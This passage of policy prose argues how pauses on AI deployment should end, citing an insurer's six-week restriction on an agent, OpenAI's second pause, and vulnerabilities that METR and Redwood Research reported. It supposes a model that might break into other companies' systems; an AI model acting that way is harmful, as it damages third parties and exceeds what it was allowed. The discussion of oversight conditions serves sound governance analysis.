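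The default if nobody decides in time should depend on the harm. The insurer can let its six-week restriction lapse, because the agent would return to full review and any remaining mistakes would affect a few people at a time. A developer whose model might break into other companies should continue the pause until it has met a stated condition, and should set a date by which someone must report on progress.

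An outsider must be able to check the condition. OpenAI's condition for ending its second pause was its own confidence in the new safeguards. It could instead have promised to wait until outside testers had spent two weeks attacking its systems and it had repaired every serious weakness they found. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research reported in October might then have come to light before the restart.
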